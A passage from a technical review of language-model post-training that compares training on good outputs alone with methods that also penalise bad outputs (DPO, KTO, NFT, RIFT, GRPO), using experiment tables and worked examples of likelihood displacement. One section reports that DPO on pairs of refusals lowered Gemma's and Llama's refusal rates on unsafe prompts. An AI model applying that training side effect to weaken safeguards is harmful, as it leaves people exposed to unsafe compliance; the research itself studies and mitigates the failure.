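| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only by penalising wrong answers came within a point of PPO on MATH and kept all of its original pass@256. Training only on right answers raised pass@1 by 10.9 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, and on MATH it did worse than the starting model at four or more samples. On AMC23, another competition set, training only on right answers gave the highest pass@1, at 62.6, and the lowest pass@256, at 92.5. Training only on wrong answers gave 60.9 and 100.

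The MATH results are the most reliable of these. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 50.0 is one problem. The runs also differed in more than their data, because PPO and GRPO had a small KL penalty and the runs trained on only one kind of answer had none.

Entropy followed the same pattern. It stayed close to the starting model's level when Zhu and colleagues trained on wrong answers only, and fell quickly when they trained on right answers only, as it had under RAFT++. PPO and GRPO were in between. An entropy bonus also keeps a policy varied, but Zhu and colleagues show that it does so by flattening the distribution, which lowers the probability of likely tokens and raises the probability of unlikely ones, whether or not they make sense.

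The Qwen3-4B experiment shows most clearly what training on wrong answers can do. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested the model in its non-thinking mode, which skips the long reasoning that its thinking mode does before answering. Trained on wrong answers alone, it reached a pass@1 of 94.0 on MATH, against 93.9 for GRPO and 94.5 for the model's thinking mode. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement and lowered the results on MATH and AMC23. The model could already solve these problems in thinking mode, so the training had to make that ability available in non-thinking mode. Reinforcing right answers strengthened the short style of answer that was already dominant, while penalising wrong ones weakened that style wherever it failed.

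Zhu and colleagues name as a limitation that both models are from the Qwen family, which is known for strong mathematical reasoning. They also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but not when they kept right answers at a tenth of their weight. They suggest using wrong answers alone as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

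### Results against filtering and DPO

NFT comes closest to a controlled measurement of what wrong answers add, because it has the same objective as filtered fine-tuning on right answers. Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, drawing new samples throughout. They used the same data, software and general settings for every method. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a later refinement of GRPO.

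| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | not reported |
| GRPO | 49.5 | not reported |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Training on wrong answers added 3.4 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger one. Right answers alone produced 83% of NFT's total gain on the smaller model and 78% on the larger. Chen and colleagues suggest that negative examples matter more as models grow, because large models have already memorised enough and need to learn from mistakes. Two models are weak evidence for that, especially as only the smaller one was specialised for mathematics.

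NFT also links supervised learning to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues prove that NFT and GRPO have identical gradients when the data are fully on-policy and each prompt has a weight of √((1 − q)/q). At a pass rate q of 20%, each right answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.5. Once the policy has moved away from the one that produced the samples, GRPO sets the gradient to zero when a probability ratio leaves a fixed range, while NFT reduces it gradually.

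Liu and colleagues trained with RIFT on stored data. They used the starting model to sample eight responses to each of 3,000 MATH problems, scored right answers +1 and wrong ones −0.2, and made three training passes over the data. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.7% with RIFT, 45.8% with filtered fine-tuning and 40.7% with DPO, up from 29.0% before training.

The DPO figure is weak evidence about DPO because of how Liu and colleagues built the pairs. They paired each model response with the dataset's own solution, and marked the response as preferred if it was correct and the dataset's solution as preferred if it wasn't. About 71% of this model's responses were correct, so if every response went into a pair, most pairs trained the model away from a correct dataset solution. The comparison with filtered fine-tuning is fairer, but Liu and colleagues gave that method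 five times RIFT's learning rate. When they trained on NuminaMath problems instead, DPO reached 46.7%, ahead of filtered fine-tuning at 45.4% and behind RIFT at 48.8%.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained on MATH, KTO scored 35.8%, close to RIFT's 37.0%, while DPO scored 31.0%. RIFT's clearest advantage over both is lower memory use. It needs no reference model and peaked at 20 gigabytes, while KTO and DPO each peaked at about 43.

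Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO using data better suited to DPO. They started from ordinary preference pairs and split them into single labelled responses for KTO. After training on the same data, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. When they kept only one response per prompt, which removed the pairing and halved the data, KTO still scored 50.0%. KTO also did better than DPO when they discarded 90% of the good responses and raised λ_D to compensate. The benefit of bad examples in KTO therefore does not depend on matching each one with a better answer.

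TOPR also beat DPO on the stored GSM8K solutions. Training on the right answers alone was stable but clearly worse. Much of TOPR's advantage came from problems the model had rarely or never solved, and only TOPR, of the four methods compared, greatly reduced outputs with no recognisable answer. Negative weights suit formatting errors because almost any alternative is an improvement. When TOPR's developers trained the same kind of model to check solutions, unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%.

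### How heavily to penalise

These methods differ widely in how much weight they give to good and bad outputs. TOPR worked best when right answers carried 10% to 20% of the total weight. Its developers adjusted this share by subtracting a constant c from every score. If half the answers are right and c is 0.7, the scores of +1 and −1 become 0.3 and −1.7, and right answers carry 15% of the weight. Zhu and colleagues' factor of 0.1 also shifts weight towards wrong answers. GRPO, and NFT when it matches GRPO, give right and wrong answers equal total weight on every prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the λs so that good responses carry 50% to 60% of the weight. In RIFT's main experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, right answers carried about 92%.

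Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the same nominal weight has different effects under different losses. RIFT multiplies its penalty by the current probability, and TOPR's penalties shrink during training, so neither method's share reflects the actual strength of its penalties for long. RIFT's results also varied little with the score given to wrong answers. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scores of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 gave averages of 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%, with standard deviations above one point.

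Under NFT the size of the penalty did matter. Without a limit, its loss penalises a wrong token more heavily the likelier the token becomes relative to the old policy. Chen and colleagues found that very large penalties lowered performance, so by default they cap the penalty at its on-policy level. The best balance between encouraging good outputs and penalising bad ones also depends on the goal. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones, and that giving bad outputs more weight may suit tasks such as preventing toxic text.

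## When training on good outputs alone keeps up with preference optimisation

Matched tests of the two families give mixed results on whether training on good outputs alone is enough. RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on mathematics, while RIFT, which also penalises wrong answers, beat filtered fine-tuning on stored samples. Tajwar and colleagues proposed a condition that would explain much of the difference. In their experiments, imitating good outputs kept up when the starting model was already likely to produce them and fell behind when it rarely did.

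### Separating three differences

Popular methods differ in several ways at once, so comparing two of them seldom shows which difference mattered. Tajwar and colleagues classified them by whether they sample on-policy, whether they reuse samples by taking more than one training step on each batch, and whether the loss contains a negative gradient.

| Method | New samples | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
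|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| Reinforce | yes | no | yes |
| DPO and IPO on stored pairs | no | – | yes |
| SFT on the chosen response of each pair | no | – | no |
| Weighted or best-of-n fine-tuning, stored samples | no | – | no |
| Weighted or best-of-n fine-tuning, resampled | yes | yes | no |

PPO and SFT on chosen responses differ in every column, so PPO's lead over SFT is poor evidence that negative examples help. DPO on stored pairs and SFT on the chosen responses from those pairs differ only in the last column.

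### Common and rare good answers

The simplest experiment was a bandit problem, in which a policy gives one answer and receives a score. Each answer had ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its score was the average of its tokens' scores. In one version, the best tokens were ones the reference model rarely produced, and in the other they were roughly the ones it produced most often. The policy trained on the true scores, so errors in a reward model could not affect the result.

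With stored samples, IPO learned a better policy than best-of-n fine-tuning or exponentially weighted fine-tuning. Tajwar and colleagues then added a term to best-of-n that lowered the probability of the worse answers, without changing the rest of the loss. This closed the gap to IPO in both versions and is the study's cleanest evidence that the negative gradient itself helps. IPO's lead over the best positive-only method was smaller when the good tokens were already common.

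Answer length also matters. If the best answer is ten tokens long and a model gives each of those tokens a probability of 30%, it produces the whole answer about six times in a million, so under imitation it has to learn that answer by combining parts of partly good ones. If the best answer were one token long, the same model would produce it 30% of the time. In a one-token version of the bandit where the best answer was already likely, best-of-n did better than IPO.

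Three further tasks used language models and a score based only on length, so the true score was known. The policies still trained on preference pairs or on a reward model fitted to those pairs.

- In Min Length, shorter responses score higher, so the best ones are rare under the reference model.
- In Mode Length, the best responses are those closest to the dataset's average length of 203, which the reference model already produces often.
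- Skew Length also rewards short responses, but 95% of the responses in the preference data have been cut short, so the data look unlike the reference model's output.

On stored data, DPO beat both SFT on the chosen responses and exponentially weighted fine-tuning in the Min Length and Skew Length tasks. In Mode Length, all three performed about equally well. More on-policy sampling, with smaller and fresher batches, likewise helped PPO in Min Length and Skew Length, where good responses were rare, but made little difference in Mode Length.

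The next table gives results at convergence in settings where good answers were rare. The bandit column shows the average score, and the other two show response length, where shorter is better.

| Method | New samples | Negative gradient | Bandit | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO, stored pairs | no | yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Exponentially weighted fine-tuning, resampled | yes | no | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
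| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| DPO or IPO, resampled | yes | yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Resampled DPO or IPO was best or tied for best on every task, and Tajwar and colleagues conclude that new samples and negative gradients help in complementary ways. Which one matters more depends on the task. On the bandit, weighted fine-tuning with new samples beat IPO without them. On Min Length the order reversed, and weighted fine-tuning took 15.5 hours to converge, compared with 1.3 for DPO on stored pairs and 0.4 for resampled DPO. The uncertainties on Skew Length, which ranged from 9 to 14, are too large to rank the first three methods.

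Reusing samples had a smaller effect, but it matters for filtered fine-tuning. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, because it stops using samples once the policy has moved too far from them. Best-of-n improved with a second pass but got worse with many, because each extra pass pulls the policy back towards the older version that generated the samples.

The full-scale experiments used general instructions. One trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences, and the other trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from stronger models such as GPT-4. In both, DPO improved the score more than SFT on the chosen responses did. One reason is that SFT also raised the probability of the rejected responses, even though it never trained on them, so the chosen responses became only slightly more likely relative to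 the rejected ones.

Two features of these experiments favour DPO. The positive-only method imitated the better of just two responses, as in the summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues. A reward model also scored the results, and on AlpacaFarm the same model had labelled the training pairs. The full-scale experiments therefore support DPO over imitating the winners of pairs, but they provide less evidence about training on strictly filtered outputs.

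### Covering the peaks or choosing one

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each kind of loss moves probability. Weighted fine-tuning on stored samples minimises the forward divergence, so the policy π spreads out to cover every *mode* (peak) of the target distribution π*. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), averages over the policy's own responses. It rises sharply when the policy gives bad responses but very little when the policy leaves out good ones, so the policy can keep it low by concentrating on a single mode.

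The two losses behave differently during training even when the model could fit the target exactly. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, X and Y, and the target gives each of them 48%, with 4% left for all bad answers together. The policy starts with 20% on X, 2% on Y and 78% on bad answers. With one logit for each of the three options, a training step of size 1 changes the logits by

forward: π*(y) − π(y)

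reverse: π(y) · [ log(π*(y)/π(y)) + KL(π ‖ π*) ]

The forward step adds 0.46 to Y's logit and 0.28 to X's, because Y is further below its target. The reverse step adds 0.59 to X's logit and only 0.11 to Y's, because the leading factor π(y) makes the update larger for answers the policy is already likely to give. The gap widens over three steps.

| | X | Y | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
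| Three forward steps | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Three reverse steps | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Target | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

After three steps, the reverse policy gives a good answer 83% of the time and the forward policy 69%, but nearly all of the reverse policy's good answers are X. Both would eventually reach the target, but real training stops long before that, so the path each policy takes affects the result. The difference in speed depends partly on the step size, which can differ between the two losses, but the difference in which good answers gain probability does not depend on it.

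This account fits DPO less well, because DPO does not minimise the reverse divergence on stored pairs. Tajwar and colleagues prove a weaker result for losses of its type, which is that for any chosen response there is some rejected response for which including the downward push widens the gap between the two at least as much as leaving it out. The proof does not guarantee this for the particular pairs in a developer's dataset.

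Resampling moves weighted fine-tuning from the covering group to the seeking group. The first small step of filtered fine-tuning matches a step of reinforcement learning, and drawing new samples before each step makes every step a first step. In symbols, when the samples come from the current policy,

E_π[ w(y) · ∇log π(y) ] = ∇E_π[ w(y) ]

so each update climbs the policy's own average weight instead of copying a fixed dataset. The same thing happens with longer rounds. In the four-answer example, five rounds of exactly fitted exponential weights at β = 0.5, each with new samples, reach the target for β = 0.1, which puts most of the probability on answer D.

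Tajwar and colleagues therefore class resampled weighted fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Their proof assumes that the two share the penalised objective, which is not quite right, because the update above doesn't penalise distance from the reference model unless a developer adds that penalty. The classification still helps explain why RAFT++, which resampled in every iteration, lost entropy quickly, as a mode-seeking method would. It also helps explain why Chaudhry's filtered fine-tuning, which sampled only once, fell well short of GRPO.

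### Why new samples help at all

The benefit of new samples is puzzling when a reward model scores them, because the reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the same stored pairs that DPO could use directly. Sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning on it gives the same policy as DPO on the stored pairs, if reward models and policies can express the same set of scores and both stages of training find their exact optimum. The version of the theorem with a reference model also assumes that the policy can represent that optimum.

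Swamy and colleagues' experiments did not match the theorem. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with identical settings so that only the data changed. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the stored pairs, and paired the best with the worst. GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries more often, and its lead in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when they varied the amount of preference data.

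They tested several explanations and rejected most of them as incomplete. Nearly tripling the training set with extra prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if new samples simply made the optimisation easier. A wider range of data for the reward model did not explain the gap either, because online training still improved on the DPO policy when every stored pair came from a single model.

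The one explanation not ruled out is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by some simple rule. DPO on stored pairs has to learn the harder skill, writing, directly from the comparisons. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of n summaries about as well as a full-sized one.

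The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this first with two-word summaries, which are easy to write, and online training added at most about one point. They then scored full summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with one particular human summary. A perfect judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online training did not improve this score. More passes of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve. The two-word test is weaker evidence, because such short summaries may leave little to improve.

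These experiments compare DPO with DPO, so they do not measure the value of negative examples. They suggest that applying a good scorer to new samples can matter more than the choice of loss. If so, filtered fine-tuning with resampling should share the advantage over DPO on stored pairs, because it also scores new samples.

Another of their theorems bears more directly on negative examples. It concerns a variant of SPIN, a method that uses an expert's response as the chosen one and the model's own sample as the rejected one. Suppose the loss is linear in the gap between them, without DPO's automatic weight. The push on the model's samples is then, on average,

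E_π[∇log π(y)] = Σ_y π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The average update is therefore exactly that of SFT on the expert's responses. Pushing down everything a model writes, good or bad, changes nothing on average, because each response is pushed down in proportion to how often it appears and the effects cancel. Negative examples drawn from the current policy can change the average update only if the size of the push depends on the response. Weighting by scores makes it do so, as does DPO's automatic weight, so the result does not apply to DPO itself.

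### A comparison across model sizes

The results of a larger test do not follow the pattern of common and rare answers. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, carried out about 240 training runs with the same software, data handling and learning rates. The runs used Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes and training problems from GSM8K, and the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at those problems. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set, and "online RL" is a version of GRPO.

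| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Online RL | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT beat DPO by 5.3 points, and online RL beat both but took about six times as long to run as SFT. At 7 billion, DPO beat SFT by 7.4 points. These results are nearly the opposite of what Tajwar and colleagues' work suggests. SFT should have kept up more easily at 7B, where the model already solved three quarters of the problems and good answers were common, than at 1.5B, where the model solved fewer than a third.

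The most likely reason is that Li ran SFT on the dataset's gold solutions rather than on the models' own filtered outputs, while DPO learned from the models' own attempts. A small model that often fails can learn reasoning from gold solutions that it would seldom have found itself. A 7B model that already solves most of the problems has less to learn from them, and copying their style may replace reasoning that worked better. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of negative examples with the effect of outside data. Running SFT on the 7B model's own correct answers would separate the two.

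Answer format accounts for another part of the reversal. The test counted an answer only if it appeared in the required form, which is why the 3B starting model scored 10.7% there but 62.9% under a looser rule that looks for a number anywhere in the response. At 7B, the looser rule raises SFT's score by 3.9 points to about 80.3% and lowers SimPO's by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, shrinking SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to less than one. The looser rule also makes mistakes, since it marked some of SimPO's correctly formatted answers wrong, but much of SimPO's gain over SFT seems to come from formatting.

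The 7B runs also differed in using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. This probably did not cause the reversal, because Li trained both ways at 3B and found similar results. SFT scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% without it, while DPO scored 16.0% with LoRA and 14.4% without it. A more serious weakness is that the 7B runs were done before a software bug was fixed. The bug gave every run the same data order regardless of its random seed. The repeated 7B runs gave identical results, so they amount to one run per method.

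Li also compared plain DPO with 19 other losses at 1.5B parameters, running each five times. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points, but this may be due more to its settings than to the method. It ran with the same β as DPO, 0.1, although β has a different meaning in a length-normalised loss.

Li's conclusion that the choice of loss makes only about a one-point difference is stronger than the data support. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but this 4.1-point difference was not significant in the corrected test. DPO's results varied by more than two points between runs, so five runs can't rule out a gain of several points. The experiment does support the weaker conclusion that a new variant's published advantage over DPO may not carry over to another setup.

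On MATH, the 1.5B models scored from 26.5% with DPO to 27.0% with SFT. This 0.54-point spread is smaller than the sampling error of a single score, about 0.6 points on 5,000 problems. All five methods used GSM8K for training, so the MATH scores measure transfer to harder problems. They give no reason to prefer either family of methods when the test differs from the training task. The spread was similarly narrow, at 0.47 points, on three tests of general reasoning.

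### Following the prompt instead of memory

Preference training did better in a comparison on a different skill. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied what a model does when the prompt contradicts something it has memorised. They found 1,089 facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could recall unaided, then gave it passages that contradicted them. They measured how often the model gave the passage's answer, among the cases where it gave either that answer or the memorised one.

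| Training | Follows the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| GRPO, five versions | 56.3–59.5% |
| SFT without conflicting passages | 58.3% |
| SFT mostly on conflicting passages | 62.0% |
| DPO | 64.6% |

Over four runs, DPO gained an average of 9.2 points and SFT on conflicting passages gained 6.3. DPO gained far more on ConFiQA, the source of its training pairs, where the rate rose from 58.6% to 96.4%. Four other models reached 94% to 98% there. Ordinary question answering stayed level at 1.5B parameters but got worse on some larger models. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) fell by 3 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 9.5 for Llama-3.2-3B.

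Gupta and Gupta describe these as comparisons of complete training recipes, not of losses. DPO made three passes over 4,500 pairs, while SFT made two passes over 1,500 examples. The much larger gain on ConFiQA may come as much from training data that matched the test as from the rejected responses. The gap between DPO and SFT was about three points on the 1,089 facts, where the training data did not match the test.

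Their analysis of the models' internals is consistent with the idea that the two methods perform similarly when a model can already do what the scores reward. They found a direction in the starting model's activations that separated cases where it followed the passage from cases where it relied on memory. Subtracting this direction from the DPO model lowered the share of facts on which it followed the passage to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of equal size. For the SFT model, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%. Adding the direction to the starting model recovered 35% of DPO's gain without noticeable side effects. Both methods therefore seem to have strengthened largely the same existing ability, and DPO strengthened it more.

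GRPO's gains were small, but four of its five versions used rewards that did not directly target following the passage, and training did improve the scores they rewarded. The fifth version rewarded giving the passage's answer and still gained only 0.8 points, in a single run. GRPO used both new samples and negative gradients, but on 61% of the training prompts all eight samples scored the same, so it could learn nothing from those prompts.

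A short round of SFT before GRPO did not solve this. After training on 200 examples, the model gave the passage's answer at least once in eight attempts on 45% of prompts, up from 38%. The share of prompts with tied scores stayed at about 62%, and the same GRPO recipe then added 0.1 points. Imitation prepares a model for reinforcement learning only if it leaves the model sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same prompt.

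### How developers order the stages

Developers often combine these families of methods, as in CUA-Master and Olmo 3. Tencent trained *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* with SFT, reinforcement learning, filtered fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning again, and is unusually explicit about why it chose that order.

The opening SFT stage gave the model broad skills and included a few tens of thousands of checked examples of reasoning before answering. Tencent used these examples to make the model reliably write out its reasoning, so that the first reinforcement learning stage had something to reward, but did not expect them to teach it to reason well. During that reinforcement learning stage, Tencent kept choosing problems near the limit of the model's ability, where scores are most likely to vary between attempts.

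For the filtered fine-tuning stage, Tencent had the improved model write new solutions rather than reusing responses from the reinforcement learning run. It judged that the old responses mixed sound reasoning with lucky guesses and reflected the narrow range of behaviour the model had by the end of the run. It trained a fresh copy of the model partly because of that narrowness. The training set also included direct answers to other questions. Tencent found that one cycle of this process was enough.

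This use of filtered fine-tuning takes advantage of its covering behaviour. Reinforcement learning had improved reasoning on a limited set of problems, and imitation extended the improvement to a broad set. The last stage used reinforcement learning again, for precision. Tencent trained two specialists from the fine-tuned model, one on tasks with graded scores, such as pointing at an object or estimating a distance, and one on tasks scored mainly as right or wrong. The graded tasks favoured short, decisive responses and the others favoured longer reasoning, so a single model trained on both would have had to compromise between the two styles. Tencent then merged the specialists' parameters.

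The finished model's average score on 38 benchmarks was the highest among models of similar size, 4.4 points ahead of the next best. The other models also differ in architecture and data, so this comparison does not measure how much the order of the stages contributed.

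## Where probability goes when a bad output is pushed down

Penalising a bad output shifts probability from it to other outputs. DPO gives the model a better response to move towards in each pair, but training often lowers the probability of both responses, as NVIDIA found when it trained Nemotron-4. This is the main reason to doubt that developers can control negative gradients.

### One pair step on the four answers

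Suppose the four-answer example has one logit per answer, and training uses a pair that prefers D to A. The DPO gradient raises D's log-probability and lowers A's, so a step of size 1 adds 1 to D's logit, subtracts 1 from A's and leaves the other two unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.239, 0.390, 0.195 and 0.177. The expected score rises from 0.275 to 0.469, compared with 0.360 after pushing only A down and 0.394 after pushing only D up. D receives about half of the probability A loses, and B and C share the rest in proportion to what they already had.

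When each answer has its own logit, the chosen answer, D, can never lose probability. The step multiplies D's probability by e, A's by 1/e and the others by 1. Rescaling then divides every probability by the average multiplier, which cannot exceed D's because D's is the largest.

### Why the chosen response can fall in a real network

At each position, a language model computes a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, that represents the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own list of numbers. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Because the model computes all the logits from the same hidden state, rather than storing a separate logit for every response, they change together when training changes the hidden state.

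In a simplified example, a model can answer only "No", "Never" or "Yes", and each token's vector has two numbers. The first measures how strongly the token negates, and the second how ordinary it is as an answer. Training uses "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one, and changes only the hidden state. The gradient moves the hidden state by the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (1, 1) − (2, 0.5) = (−1, 0.5). Each token's logit changes by the inner product of that movement with the token's vector.

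| Token | Vector | Logit change per step | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.681 | 0.237 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 0.5) | −1.75 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +1.5 | 0.05 | 0.296 | 0.761 |

"Never" is a stronger negation than "No", so raising "No" relative to "Never" also moves the model away from negation and towards "Yes". Over the two steps, the odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 8.5 to about 104. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling, and a developer who watched only the loss would miss the shift towards "Yes".

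*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. Real training also changes the token vectors, and that part of the update favours the chosen token, as updating separate logits does. Displacement happens when the effect of the change in the hidden state outweighs that of the change in the token vectors. The paper's analysis shows that this is more likely when the chosen and rejected tokens have more similar vectors.

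### Experiments with one prompt and one token

To isolate the effect, Razin and colleagues asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After a short round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt of this kind, with chosen and rejected responses of one token each. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

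| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

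The chosen token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96, but the size of the fall was a poor guide to the harm. The largest fall was harmless because Llama's probability moved from "Yes" to variants such as "yes", which are separate tokens with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign, and call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to something much worse, as when training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. In the table, catastrophic displacement occurred only when the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning.

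Other researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or responses with many tokens. These experiments show that none of these is necessary, because displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one example with one-token responses. It also occurred without the SFT stage, and with IPO in place of DPO. However, developers don't train models on a single prompt, so the sizes of the falls are weak evidence about ordinary runs.

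### Measuring which pairs cause it

Real responses contain many tokens, so Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity for whole responses, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let S_c be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and S_r the same sum for the rejected response. Then

**CHES = S_c · S_r − S_c · S_c**

where the dot is the inner product. If S_c is (3, 1), a rejected response with S_r = (4, 2) gives 14 − 10 = 4, while one with S_r = (−1, 3) gives 0 − 10 = −10. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score simplifies the underlying theory, which multiplies each pair of hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients were positive in practice, and set them all to 1.

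They tested the CHES score on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, they took five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest CHES scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the ranking by CHES matched the ranking by displacement exactly. Chosen responses gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost a lot of it in the high-scoring ones. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, nor the similarity of the final hidden states alone predicted displacement. Two responses with quite different wording can therefore still cause it.

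The score also depends on the lengths of the two responses. On UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's hidden states for the two responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to it. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. For filtering, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that divides by the lengths, because otherwise the filter would favour pairs with long chosen responses.

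### Training to refuse that made models comply

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from the model and used a judge model to label each one as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type.

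DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training data had no examples that favoured helpfulness over safety, so the usual trade-off between the two can't explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and probability shifted to responses that complied with the prompt. The refusal rate fell whether Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals. Pairs of the same type also tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal.

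DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it when trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. A developer who already has refusal labels could try keeping only the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, which takes less compute.

### The squeezing effect

Ren (2025) offers a different explanation of displacement, based only on the push on the rejected response. The thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, includes joint work with Danica Sutherland and describes a *squeezing effect* caused by badly applied negative gradients. When training pushes down one response, most of the freed probability goes to the response that was already most likely.

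The effect is easiest to see when the rejected answer is unlikely. In the four-answer example, suppose D is preferred to C. The table compares a step of size 1 that only pushes C down with the full pair step.

| Answer | Score | Start | After pushing C down | After the pair step, D over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.612 | 0.504 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.301 | 0.303 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
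| D | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.137 |
| Expected score | | 0.275 | 0.193 | 0.297 |

Pushing down C alone also shrinks D, so A, the worst answer, gains more probability than C loses. As in the earlier step that pushed A down, probability moves to the alternative that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland proposed that this explains why chosen responses lose probability under DPO.

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation. They prove that the chosen response never loses probability when the hidden state is held fixed, as it is in Ren and Sutherland's analysis, so displacement requires the hidden state to change. In the last column of the table, for example, the push up on D more than cancels the squeeze on it, and D's probability nearly triples.

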